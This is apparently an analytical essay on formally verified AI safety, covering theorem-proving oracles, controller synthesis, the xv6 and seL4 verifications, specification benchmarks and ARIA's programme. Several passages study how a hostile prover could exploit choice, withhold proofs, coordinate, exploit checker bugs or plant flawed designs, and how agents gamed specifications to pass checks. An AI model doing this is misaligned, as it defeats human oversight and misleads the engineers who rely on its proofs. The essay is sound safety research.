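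People can make this harder by mixing in theorems whose proofs they already have and treating a failure on one of those as suspicious, although this tests only the easier theorems. They can also reset the machine after each question so that it has no memory of earlier ones, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one question to the next. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists resetting among the controls that researchers have suggested for oracles. Using several different machines would help too, unless they all withheld the same proofs. Bob thinks that AIs could coordinate in this way even without communicating.

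So the first premise is reasonable for a few questions, but it weakens as people ask more and let each answer determine the next question. It also depends on the checker having no exploitable bugs, because the checker has to read a file that a possibly hostile machine wrote. Even Lean's small kernel has had such bugs.

### Finding a controller and proving it safe

Engineers often don't have a finished design to verify, so they would like a machine to find a controller (the program that operates a device) and prove that it is safe. People fix the pattern of the statement, "controller $c$ meets specification $S$ in world model $W$", and the machine chooses $c$.

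A room's heating and cooling system is a simple example. Let $x$ be the difference between the room's temperature and the desired one. Every minute the controller changes the temperature by $-kx$, which leaves a difference of $(1-k)x$. The specification requires the difference to shrink by at least half every minute, so a controller is acceptable if

$$|1-k| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 0.5 \leq k \leq 1.5.$$

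If engineers write $k$ to three decimal places, there are 1,001 acceptable controllers, and the machine's choice among them carries about 10 bits.

Some of these controllers are better than others. With $k = 1$ the room reaches the right temperature in a minute. With $k = 1.5$ a room that is 4 degrees too cold becomes 2 degrees too warm, then 1 degree too cold, and so on. The system keeps switching between heating and cooling, which may wear it out. The engineers didn't think of wear when they wrote the specification, so it left the choice of $k$ to the machine. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers would leave the machine far more choices like this.

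This request is safer than asking for suggestions of any kind, because every controller the machine can return meets a specification that people wrote. If the specification covered everything people cared about, it wouldn't matter which of these controllers the machine returned. But when it has gaps, a hostile machine can look for the controller that meets the specification and does the most damage through them. An honest machine may also find a bad controller if it searches hard for a property that the gaps make easier to achieve.

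Engineers could remove the choice by asking for one particular controller, such as the acceptable one with the smallest $k$. The answer is 0.500, and the machine must also prove that every smaller value fails, which is easy here. For general programs, it would have to prove that no program earlier in some fixed order meets the specification, which is usually much harder than verifying one program. Removing the choice keeps the machine from choosing a harmful design, but the engineers also lose its help in choosing a good one. Here they get $k = 0.5$, the acceptable controller that corrects the temperature most slowly.

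### Getting a design from yes-or-no answers

People can use a one-bit machine to recover a design by asking a series of questions, even though a single answer can show only that an acceptable design exists. If they write a controller as a string of binary digits, they can ask the machine to prove either that some acceptable controller begins with 0 or that none does. Once they know the first digit, they ask about the second in the same way. A controller of 1,000 digits takes about 1,000 questions.

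The machine has very little influence over the result. If the procedure finishes, it always produces the same controller, the first acceptable one in numerical order, so the machine can only choose whether and when to stop. It can stop at any of 1,000 questions or finish the procedure, which gives it about 10 bits of choice. If people discard unfinished results, it has only one bit. People can still receive a 1,000-bit design this way, so limiting a machine's control over its output does not by itself make it useless.

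Negative answers are harder to prove. One example is enough to prove that an acceptable controller begins with 0, but a proof that none does may have to rule out $2^{999}$ possibilities. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the prover, can help. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, it has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that exchanges of this general kind can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. This includes the questions about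 controllers, as long as a computer can test each candidate with that much memory.

It is less clear how much extra work the prover would have to do. A machine that can find a good controller may be unable to prove to a checker that no earlier one exists.

People could use such a machine to look for faults in software or to design computer chips that meet a specification. More ambitiously, they could ask it to design molecular machines, since the laws of chemistry are mathematical. In every case, somebody must first write down exactly what the design has to do. This is routine for a chip but might be most of the work for a molecular machine, and nobody has a mathematical definition of an AI that is good for humanity. This reply therefore does not refute the second and third premises, although a machine with a narrow output can be more useful than Bob allows.

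### What would count as useful

Bob supports the third premise with MIRI's own experience, saying that "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". The researchers almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was provable, and when this did happen, it lasted perhaps a week. He thinks the machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead.

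This is one participant's account of an unusual subject. MIRI worked on questions such as how an AI could trust a more capable successor that it had designed, and much of the difficulty was in finding the right definitions. By contrast, an engineer who wants to prove that a program never divides by zero already knows which theorem to prove. Safety proofs for advanced AI could resemble either case, and which one may depend on the system.

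Bob also sets a high standard for usefulness. He wants an AI that could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence, at least for a time, and he calls this a pivotal achievement. When Alice says her machine could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years, he replies that this would be one more contribution to a large pool. Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing such a machine to scissors wrapped in foam rubber, which are safe but can cut only clay, and nobody knows how to do enough good by cutting clay.

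Other people who worry about the same dangers reject this standard. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discusses his claim that nothing strong enough to stop all other dangerous AI is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". It agrees that an act this powerful would be unsafe, and gives this as a reason not to encourage any single actor to attempt one. If safety instead comes from many people's work, we should hope for machines that contribute to that work. A machine that reliably proved theorems about computer security could contribute, even though it would not settle the future of AI by itself.

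Calling such a machine "useless" is therefore too strong unless one accepts Bob's standard. His argument still matters for guaranteed-safe AI, because its proponents want proofs about particular powerful systems, not just a general contribution to mathematics. Someone has to supply the statements to be proved.

### When the machine suggests theorems

Alice finally proposes letting the machine suggest what to prove, for instance by outlining a design for an AI that can safely build its successors. Bob fears that the outline would contain a trap. Even if a theorem about the design were correct, the resulting AI might give in to blackmail, or let a tiny chance of an enormous reward override everything else. Researchers have already found several such weaknesses, and a more intelligent machine might use one that they haven't found.

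The fourth premise is plausible because a suggested theorem comes with definitions, and a reader who checks the proof may accept them without asking what they leave out. Human researchers also suggest flawed designs, but they don't usually search for flaws that their colleagues are likely to miss.

The premise is weaker if the suggestions don't come from the machine people distrust. Researchers could take suggestions from colleagues, or from a modest AI system they have good reason to trust, and use the more powerful machine only to prove them. The powerful machine's output would then be as narrow as the provability oracle's. But the suggestions would be only as good as the weaker system can make them, which is a serious limitation if, as Bob says, choosing the theorems is most of the work. Even so, a modest system that offers twenty mediocre candidates may save researchers time when proofs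 are easy to get.

### Mathematical oracles inside larger systems

"Oracle" can mean a superintelligence that only answers questions, or a component that a larger AI system or people consult about one subject. Sarma and Hay are mainly interested in components, and they regard computer algebra programs, which solve equations and calculate integrals, as primitive mathematical oracles. They hope stronger ones could help prove that other parts of an AI system work as their designers specified. The dialogue doesn't consider this modest use for given theorems.

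Computer algebra programs make mistakes that a proof assistant would not. A program may give the integral of $x^n$ as

$$\int x^n\,dx = \frac{x^{n+1}}{n+1},$$

which is correct in general but involves division by zero when $n = -1$. The right answer in that case is $\ln x$. Someone who substitutes $-1$ into the formula gets nonsense.

Proof assistants and computer algebra programs work well together. Sarma and Hay describe a proof by induction that $n^5 \leq 5^n$ for every whole number $n \geq 5$. The proof assistant Isabelle set up the induction, and the algebra program Maple expanded $(n+1)^5$, which one step required. Neither could have completed the proof alone. If a proof assistant accepts an algebra program's results without checking them, an error in those results can lead to a false theorem. Building the algebra program inside the proof assistant is safer because it then has to prove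 every simplification, but this means rebuilding software that represents hundreds of years of labour.

Sarma and Hay think that flaws in a mathematical oracle are not inherently risky as long as people use it only for mathematics. The flaws may become dangerous when the oracle is part of a larger system that can exploit them, for instance to mislead its users. A flawless prover may also be dangerous as part of a larger system. If its one-bit answers go straight to a program that trades shares or operates machinery, they lead to actions in the world, and the whole system can be unsafe even if the prover itself is safely contained.

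### An agent that only grows a library

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that has more freedom than the provability oracle but still deals only with mathematics. Their agent interacts with a formal theorem prover and may only add facts to a library. They propose it as a way to automate the skilled work of verifying AI systems without first building an AI with human-level general ability. They argue that it would never encounter actions that meaningfully affect the real world. It would also learn only from mathematics and computer science, and in their view its ignorance of most other things would limit its potential to seek power.

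The agent does more than prove given theorems. It is also allowed to formalise existing statements, reason about them and develop "related theories". Developing a theory involves some goal selection, even if people choose the general subject, because the agent must decide which definitions to introduce and which consequences are worth recording. The same sentence in a paper can have several formal versions, so formalising it also involves choices.

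If an agent adds 1,000 facts to a library and picks each from a million possibilities, it makes about 20,000 bits of choices. The library is useful only if people or other programs rely on it, and when they do, those choices have effects. Suppose the agent defines a collision between two cars as their centres being at the same point. Every theorem it proves about collisions may be valid, but an engineer who uses the library could obtain a proof that a controller never causes a collision, even though it lets the cars' bodies overlap. An agent with no bad intentions could choose this definition because it is simple.

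Since the agent's output is so wide, its safety depends more on its having neither the knowledge nor the motive to misuse that output. Narrow training can help, because a machine that has no idea that people exist cannot plan to deceive them. AlphaProof's search, for instance, used no information about anything outside its formulas. But the literature of mathematics and computer science is much broader, covering operating systems, attacks on computer networks, the training of AI systems and the mathematics of bargaining and conflict. A sufficiently capable reader could infer a good deal about the people who wrote it.

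The training plan also relies on broader systems. Dalrymple and colleagues would first index the formal and informal literature with an AI at level 3 of Anthropic's safety scale, which covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Next, similarly capable language models would extract statements and definitions and formalise them. A translation model and a prover, both large language models, would then improve together through reinforcement learning. Training the final agent only on the formal output might limit what it knows. But the broader models would still have chosen many of the definitions in that output, so an auditor would also have to consider those models' errors and goals.

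Narrow training looks less likely than it did when the proposal appeared in 2024. The strongest provers, such as h1 and AlphaProof Nexus, now rely mainly on general language models. These models were trained on text about people, companies and computers, so an argument that assumes the prover has no information about the outside world does not apply to them.

A narrowly trained machine might still be good enough. Minimo learned from axioms alone, though only in small areas of mathematics, and verifying AI systems may not require the best prover. Developers have had little reason to find out how far narrow training can go, because general models were available and worked better. Someone who wants the safety benefit would probably have to accept a weaker prover, at least at first, or pay for separate training.

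The provability oracle doesn't have this problem, because its safety doesn't depend on the machine's ignorance or good intentions. One can put a general model behind the same one-bit checker, provided the model has no other way to affect the world. One can also make the library agent more like the oracle by having people write each formal statement before the agent sees it and rebuilding every accepted proof in a standard form. The agent would then have almost no choice about what enters the library, but the library would grow only as fast as people could write its statements.

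## Whether safety proofs require open-ended research

A safety proof needs a model of the system, a specification, a certificate and a proof that the certificate has the required properties. The model and the specification make up the target statement, and a machine can search for the certificate and the proof. Benchmarks for verified software use a similar division. *AlgoVeri* (2026), for example, separates a verified program into specification, implementation and proof.

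### A boat in a canal

Suppose a boat steers itself along the middle of a canal. Let $x$ be its distance from the middle in metres, positive on the right and negative on the left, and let $x'$ be the rate at which $x$ changes. The steering gives $x' = -x$, so the boat moves back towards the middle, more slowly as it gets closer. It starts with $|x| \leq 1$ and hits a bank if $|x| \geq 2$. The target statement is that no path starting with $|x| \leq 1$ ever reaches $|x| \geq 2$.

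This equation is easy to solve, but engineers usually can't solve the equations of a realistic system. A barrier certificate lets them prove safety anyway. It is a function $B$ of the system's state that satisfies three conditions:

1. $B \leq 0$ at every starting point.
2. $B > 0$ at every unsafe point.
3. $B$ never increases along any path.

A path that starts with $B$ at or below zero can then never reach a point where $B$ is positive, so it can't reach an unsafe point. For the boat, $B = x^2 - 2$ works. At the starting points $x^2 \leq 1$, so $B \leq -1$. At the unsafe points $x^2 \geq 4$, so $B \geq 2$. Along any path,

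$$B' = 2x \cdot x' = -2x^2 \leq 0.$$

A machine could find this certificate by trying functions of the form $x^2 - c$, all of which satisfy the third condition. The other two conditions hold whenever $1 \le c < 4$. The engineer has no reason to care which value the machine picks, because each one proves the same theorem.

If wind can also push the boat sideways at up to 3 metres per second, the equation becomes $x' = -x + d$ with $|d| \leq 3$. Starting from $x = 1$ in a steady wind of $d = 3$, the boat is at $3 - 2e^{-t}$ after $t$ seconds and hits the bank after about 0.7 seconds. The target statement is false, so no certificate exists. A good prover might find this counterexample, but the engineer still needs a safe boat and must ask the prover for a different theorem.

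| What the engineer changes | New target | A certificate that works |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption about wind | Wind of at most 1.5, banks at 2 | $x^2 - 3.24$ |
| The specification | Wind of at most 3, banks at 4 | $x^2 - 12.25$ |
| The controller | $x' = -2x + d$, wind of at most 3, banks at 2 | $x^2 - 3.24$ |

With any wind, the third condition is too strict, because a gust can push the boat away from the middle and so increase $B$. It is enough that $B$ falls whenever it equals zero. For $B = x^2 - 3.24$ this happens at $|x| = 1.8$, and with a wind of at most 1.5,

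$$B' = 2x(-x + d) \leq -2(1.8)^2 + 2(1.8)(1.5) = -6.48 + 5.40 = -1.08.$$

The boat therefore never gets past 1.8 metres. The original certificate, $x^2 - 2$, no longer works because it equals zero at about 1.41 metres, where the steering is too weak to overcome a wind of 1.5.

A proof checker would accept all three revised theorems, but they are useful in different circumstances. Assuming weaker wind is reasonable only if the boat stays in port on windy days. Moving the banks to 4 metres limits the boat to canals at least 8 metres wide. The stronger steering may cost more. The engineer has to choose among them based on weather records, customers' needs and money. A machine rewarded for any accepted proof could assume there is no wind.

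Some of the revision can be reduced to search. If the engineer decides to replace the steering but keep the wind and the banks the same, a machine can search for a number $k$ that makes $x' = -kx + d$ safe, and it will find that any $k$ above 1.5 works. But deciding to change the steering rather than the timetable or the route is goal selection.

### The effort behind seL4

The boat example is too simple to show how much work each part takes in practice. The verification of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), is a better guide. Gerwin Klein and colleagues report in *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (2009) that they spent about four person-months writing an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Proving that about 8,700 lines of C code met this specification took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into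 tools and libraries. In the longer of the proof's two main stages, about 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants.

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For the boat, $B \leq 0$ is an invariant. For a kernel, one might be that no program is using a block of memory listed as free. Invariants can be very hard to find, but they are subgoals, so people who rely on the final theorem don't need to approve them.

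Writing the specification thus took under 2 per cent as long as the proof. This supports the view in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) that verified software is rare mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand. The specification also seems to have been good. Ammann notes that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But kernel designers already had decades of experience with what a kernel should do. Four person-months is the time it took to write down a fairly mature idea, so it doesn't indicate how long it would take to formalise an idea that nobody has yet made precise.

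### An operating system verified by AI agents

If AI makes proofs easier to produce, people should spend a larger share of their time on the specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, give the most detailed account so far of what happens when AI writes the proofs. They used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. One of their theorems states that when a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in reply, however its processors interleave their work. Other parts of the theorem cover files that must survive a loss of power.

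The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. The proofs about individual kernel functions take up 445,970 lines, the specifications of those functions 85,030, and the kernel's abstractions and invariants 145,938. People can leave most of this unread, including most of the specifications, because the function specifications help prove the final theorem but don't appear in its statement. If two of them conflict, the final proof fails. Someone auditing the theorem that the file system stays consistent would have to read 499 definitions (4,035 lines) and trust an existing processor model of about 21,000 lines.

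The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at inventing abstractions. When they worked on the file system, they described everything in terms of the contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce abstractions for a file, a directory and a file system tree, and the agents then completed the proofs. The researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

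On several larger tasks, an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that each time, they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves. They discarded the agent's work and started again with a more precise goal, and three of the tasks took three attempts. They also learned to ask an agent to prove a specification even when they were unsure of it, because the places where the proof failed showed what the specification had missed.

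Most of this human work went into subgoals, and a better machine might do it without help. Some of it, however, changed what the project proved or what the system did:

- An early theorem about crashes assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. It was therefore worthless as a guarantee about saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers noticed only when they asked whether the project was finished.
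- The command to stop process number 0, which should do nothing, marked an unused slot in the process table, so that some future process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's safety invariants. The researchers found it because the specification they had to write for the command looked odd.
- The original kernel could print error messages even while another process had locked the console, which helps students find their mistakes. This made it impossible to prove that messages never overflow the console's buffer. The researchers changed the kernel to respect the lock, since the feature matters less in a verified system.

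The last case resembles the boat example because the researchers changed the system so that a theorem about it would be true. They could reasonably do so because they knew xv6 was for teaching students, a purpose that a proof checker has no information about.

The finished theorem restricts what the computer may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that did nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print. They also found a mistake in the processor model when they couldn't complete a proof about memory. The model could restore a memory mapping that another processor had just removed, and its developers agreed that this was a mistake. Before the correction, the target statement included this incorrect description of the processor.

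This is one project, described by the people who ran it, who don't report how many hours they spent on each kind of work. It shows that machines can now write proofs on the scale of a small operating system, and suggests that the people involved will still have a lot of work to do.

### Benchmarks for proving and for specifying

Several benchmarks test these skills separately. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs meet them. The benchmark uses Lean and two systems designed for software, Dafny and Verus, in which an automated solver fills in much of the proof. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, set the same task for whole software projects, where a change to one part can break proofs elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in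 Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, instead asked models to write the specification from an English description and a working program. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) is a similar test in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Program and proof | 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task if any model solved it |
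| Ye and colleagues | Programs and proofs for a whole project | Best system completed 27 of 43 projects |
| Yang and colleagues | Specification | Best model succeeded on 28% of 164 problems |
| *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* | Specification | 8.6% of 650 runs with the best prompting method passed an automatic check |

The evidence that models are much worse at writing specifications than at proving things about them is weaker than it looks from the table. Yang and colleagues tested each specification by asking a model to prove that it accepted hundreds of correct input-output pairs. The specification failed if a model could prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect pairs. With the best model doing the proving, specifications by human experts passed the tests on correct pairs only 30 per cent of the time. Most of these specifications were presumably right, but the prover was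 too weak to confirm it, so the 28 per cent score may reflect the same weakness. The TLA+ result is also hard to interpret, because it covers only open-weight models, and the zero scores under the other prompting methods reflected problems such as missing files.

One problem from Yang and colleagues shows how a specification can be too weak. A program must sort the entries in every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others alone. Given $[5, 1, 2, 3]$, it should return $[3, 1, 2, 5]$. The specification has to require that the chosen entries end up in order, that the other entries don't move, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Without the last requirement, a program could return $[0, 1, 2, 0]$ and still be proved correct.

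Such mistakes are common when people don't review specifications closely. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate many of their specifications from one language to another. When they inspected a random sample of the solved tasks, they found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were badly translated. The proofs were still valid, but for different tasks from the ones intended. In a separate test on one set of problems, giving the models an English description as well as the formal specification didn't improve their success rate. This would make sense if the models' output was aimed only at passing the checker, since the description doesn't change what the checker accepts.

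The results from whole projects resemble those from seL4 and xv6. In the main test by Ye and colleagues, the best system, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 63 per cent of the projects in the 90 minutes allowed. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it hadn't found. The difficulty is in finding subgoals, and it arises even when people have written every target in advance. Newer models would probably do better.

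In five runs of the same test, a system avoided a hard proof by replacing the original algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It could then prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. Ye and colleagues consider these replacements legitimate, but they were less efficient. Preventing that loss would have required adding speed to the specifications.

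Defects in security software can be more serious. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and verified. One, an encoder designed to resist quantum computers, was correct for only one choice of parameters. Another derived cryptographic keys with some elements transposed. Both met every proof requirement. Catching such defects required checks weaker than proof, such as tests against known data, trials against other people's software and human review of the specifications.

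### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Source of the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Instructions in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | People write formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
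| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | AI writes a specification made of parts, and people audit every part |
| 6 | People write formal specifications of comprehensive properties, with substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete formal description of everything people might want in every context |

The boat's specification is at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing such specifications is routine in the design of automatic controllers and often possible for ordinary software. Their examples include proving that a robot avoids collisions and that no one can log into a computer without the right credentials. An existing program can also serve as the specification for its replacement, as in the translation from C to Rust. Engineers in these areas have many statements to prove, and a machine that only proved them would be valuable.

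Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers can't formally state that a car's vision system always recognises pedestrians. But they can formally state that the car never hits one, because that is a claim about positions and speeds. To prove it, they would still need a model that relates the camera's errors to the car's movements.

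At level 4, a neural network might decide which situations are harmful, and a formula would forbid the system to cause them. A proof would then show that the system avoids whatever the network labels as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which usually agrees with people's judgement can stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human choices has a related problem, because different preferences can explain the same choices. A driver who always stops for pedestrians may care about them or fear the police. More observations of the same kind will not settle which, and the difference matters if a machine later has to act where there are no police.

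### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme and has had to decide which of these tasks deserve public money. Ammann's programme page lists a budget of £59 million. The original 2024 plan included money for a dedicated team to train AI systems to do the modelling and proving. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA ended the selection process for that team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant.

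ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the programme's software tools. It also widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software, hardware and groups of AI agents. It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

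Trust increasingly depends on the specifications, so the May 2026 thesis, which Ammann wrote as the new director, covers tools to help people write them, work out what they want, and find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For the boat, such a tool might show a path that hits the bank in a strong wind and prompt the engineer to check whether the wind can be that strong. The programme's goals also include monitors that compare a running system with its model. A boat whose safety proof assumes a wind of at most 1.5 could carry a wind gauge and return to port when the reading gets too high.

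Ammann also treats the choice of specification as partly political. A rule that limits the probability of an accident must set a maximum, and people who live beside a power station may want a lower one than its owners do. No theorem prover can settle that disagreement. The programme plans to study ways for groups to deliberate and bargain over such choices.

ARIA stopped paying for better provers and paid more for tools that help people with the statements to be proved. This is some evidence that its directors expect statements to be scarcer than provers. The turn to cybersecurity also took the programme into a field where many statements are already available, but ARIA gave a different reason for it, the urgency of defending computers against AI-assisted attacks. Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology. So the change doesn't show that specifications for physical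 systems had turned out to be too difficult.

### Statements that nobody knows how to write

The most ambitious uses of guaranteed-safe AI need specifications that cover what a general AI system says and intends. Consider honesty. One might try to require, for every input $q$ and every claim $p$,

$$M \text{ asserts } p \text{ in response to } q \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Bel}(M, q, p),$$

where $M$ is the AI system and $\mathrm{Bel}(M, q, p)$ means that $M$ believes $p$ while answering $q$. The formula looks precise, but it is only as good as the definition of $\mathrm{Bel}$, which has to pick out beliefs from the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that extracting beliefs from such a system is difficult.

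Researchers could train a second, smaller program to predict from those numbers whether $M$ believes a claim, and use its output as the definition. A theorem about that output would at least be well defined. But the program might have learned to detect whether most people would accept the claim, which usually gives the same answer. $M$ could then satisfy the specification while repeating popular errors that it "knew" to be false. To discover this problem, researchers would need an example where $M$'s belief differs from the popular one. To fix it, they would need a better definition, which might have its own counterexamples. This process is much closer to how Lakatos's students revised their definition of a polyhedron than to the search for $c$ in $x^2 - c$.

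Some properties of neural networks do have exact statements. A common one is that small changes to an image $x$ never alter the label $f(x)$ that a network gives it:

$$\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

where $\|x' - x\|$ measures how much the two images differ. A prover can work on this for a particular network and image. The statement is useful against one kind of attack, but it doesn't say that the label is right, and it is silent about a picture that has been rotated. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this network is not planning to deceive its users".

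Harm raises a further problem because people disagree about what counts as harmful. A doctor's blunt advice may hurt a patient's feelings and save the patient's life. Whether the advice was harmful depends on what happens afterwards and on how much weight one gives each effect. A formal definition has to classify every such case, including those on which thoughtful people disagree.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbolic models and not directly to the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. His argument is a reason for caution about claims of proven safety in the physical world. It is weaker against proofs about software, because software is already close to a mathematical object.

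Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, into an empirical side, which researchers can evaluate by experiment, and a conceptual side, where they have to rely more on judging arguments. He thinks the conceptual side is harder to automate safely because it is harder to evaluate. Deciding what should count as honesty in a neural network seems to belong largely to the conceptual side, since a proof checker can't check whether a definition is the right one.

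Dalrymple and colleagues reply that these difficulties aren't unique to their proposal, since most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what the system should do. This is fair, since developers who train a model with rewards also have to choose what to reward. But those developers can start with a rough measure and correct it when tests reveal bad behaviour, whereas a safety proof was supposed to provide assurance that testing cannot. If people discover that a specification was wrong only when the system misbehaves, the proof has lost much of its advantage.

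People may also be able to avoid these definitions by using formal proofs to secure the computers an AI system runs on, limit its internet access, and ensure that an off switch works. The statements to be proved are much easier to write than a definition of harm, although the one about the off switch also requires a model of the hardware. Such proofs would make a dangerous system easier to contain, but would not establish that it is honest or that its advice is good.

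### Letting AI propose and people choose

As a compromise, AI systems could draft specifications and people could decide which to adopt, as at level 5. This would work well in the boat example. A machine could report that the original theorem is false, describe the three repairs and supply a proof for each. This would save the engineer most of the work, and they would need to know only about wind, canals and costs to choose between the repairs.

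Ye and colleagues used a version of this arrangement to build their benchmark. AI agents translated or drafted the specifications, and people reviewed each stage before the next began. For Python projects, the agents first drafted the requirements in English, then formalised those the reviewers approved. The researchers also let AI systems submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that several contradicted one another. For example, a program can easily satisfy either "the output is sorted" or "the output is the same as the input", but no program can satisfy both for every list. These checks exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

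So the compromise is practical for ordinary software, and machines can help audit specifications as well as draft them. But these checks only catch specifications that require too much or require incompatible things. They miss specifications that require too little, because these are easy to satisfy and contain no contradictions. Ye and colleagues note that their method can't ensure that specifications are correct or complete, so people still had to review them all.

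Another idea from Dalrymple and colleagues helps with some weak specifications. An AI system could look for cases that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects, and show them to a person. In the sorting problem, if only one draft requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, the system could produce $[0, 1, 2, 0]$ as an output that only the weaker draft accepts. Anyone who understands the task will see which draft is better without reading either formula. The method can't reveal a requirement that both drafts omit, such as a limit on running time.

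Scale is another difficulty. Suppose a machine drafts 500 definitions, about as many as the xv6 file system theorem depends on. If one in ten contains a mistake and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, five wrong definitions will remain, and one may be enough to make the theorem misleading. These rates are invented, but people can easily miss something even when it is written down for them. In the xv6 project, the agents' design notes ran to 165,505 lines, and the warning about the crash theorem was one item in a long list of details. An untrusted system that suggests what to prove could leave out such a warning to hide a flaw.

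Better tools and independent AI reviewers could reduce these errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that after one agent had struggled for two days, two extra agents asked to criticise its plan uncovered serious problems within hours. But that plan had a clear test of success, which was whether the proof went through.

The compromise depends most on whether people can recognise a good specification. They can for the boat and the sorting program, because they can look at a particular path or list and say whether it is acceptable. They can also judge many cases of harm, but they will disagree about others, so they need a fair way to settle disagreements. With the inner workings of a neural network, even individual cases are hard to judge. Someone choosing between two definitions of honesty would have to look at a case where the two give different results and say whether the network was being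 honest, which is the question the definitions are meant to answer.

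## Whether world models require open-ended research

The proof that the boat stays off the banks assumes a world model in which steering obeys $x' = -x + d$ and only the wind pushes the boat sideways. A proof checker doesn't test whether these assumptions hold for the real boat. If a passing barge throws the boat two metres to the right, the boat will hit the bank even though the theorem is true. To test the model, someone has to go to the canal and measure. Even a thousand trips that match the model don't show what will happen in conditions that none of them met.

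A theorem can, however, say how one model relates to another. Suppose a detailed model gives the boat's exact distance $x$ from the middle. Each second the steering halves that distance and the wind then moves the boat up to half a metre either way, so its next position is $x/2 + d$ with $|d| \leq 0.5$. A coarser model has only three zones, the centre ($|x| \leq 1$), the edge ($1 < |x| < 2$) and the bank ($|x| \geq 2$), and lists which zones the boat can enter next. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if it allows every move that the detailed model allows:

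$$x \to y \;\text{ and }\; x \in A \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{there is a zone } B \text{ with } y \in B \text{ and } A \to B.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition that covers probabilities. In this example, a boat in the centre ends up at most $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ metre out, so it stays in the centre. A boat at the edge ends up less than $1.5$ metres out. The coarse model can therefore leave out every move to the bank and still be sound, and a proof of safety in the coarse model also applies to the detailed one. If the wind could move the boat by 0.8 metres, the coarse model would have to add a move from the centre to the edge.

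A prover can work on such a claim once both models exist. But if the detailed model leaves out barges, every sound abstraction of it will leave them out too.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program |
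| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
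| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

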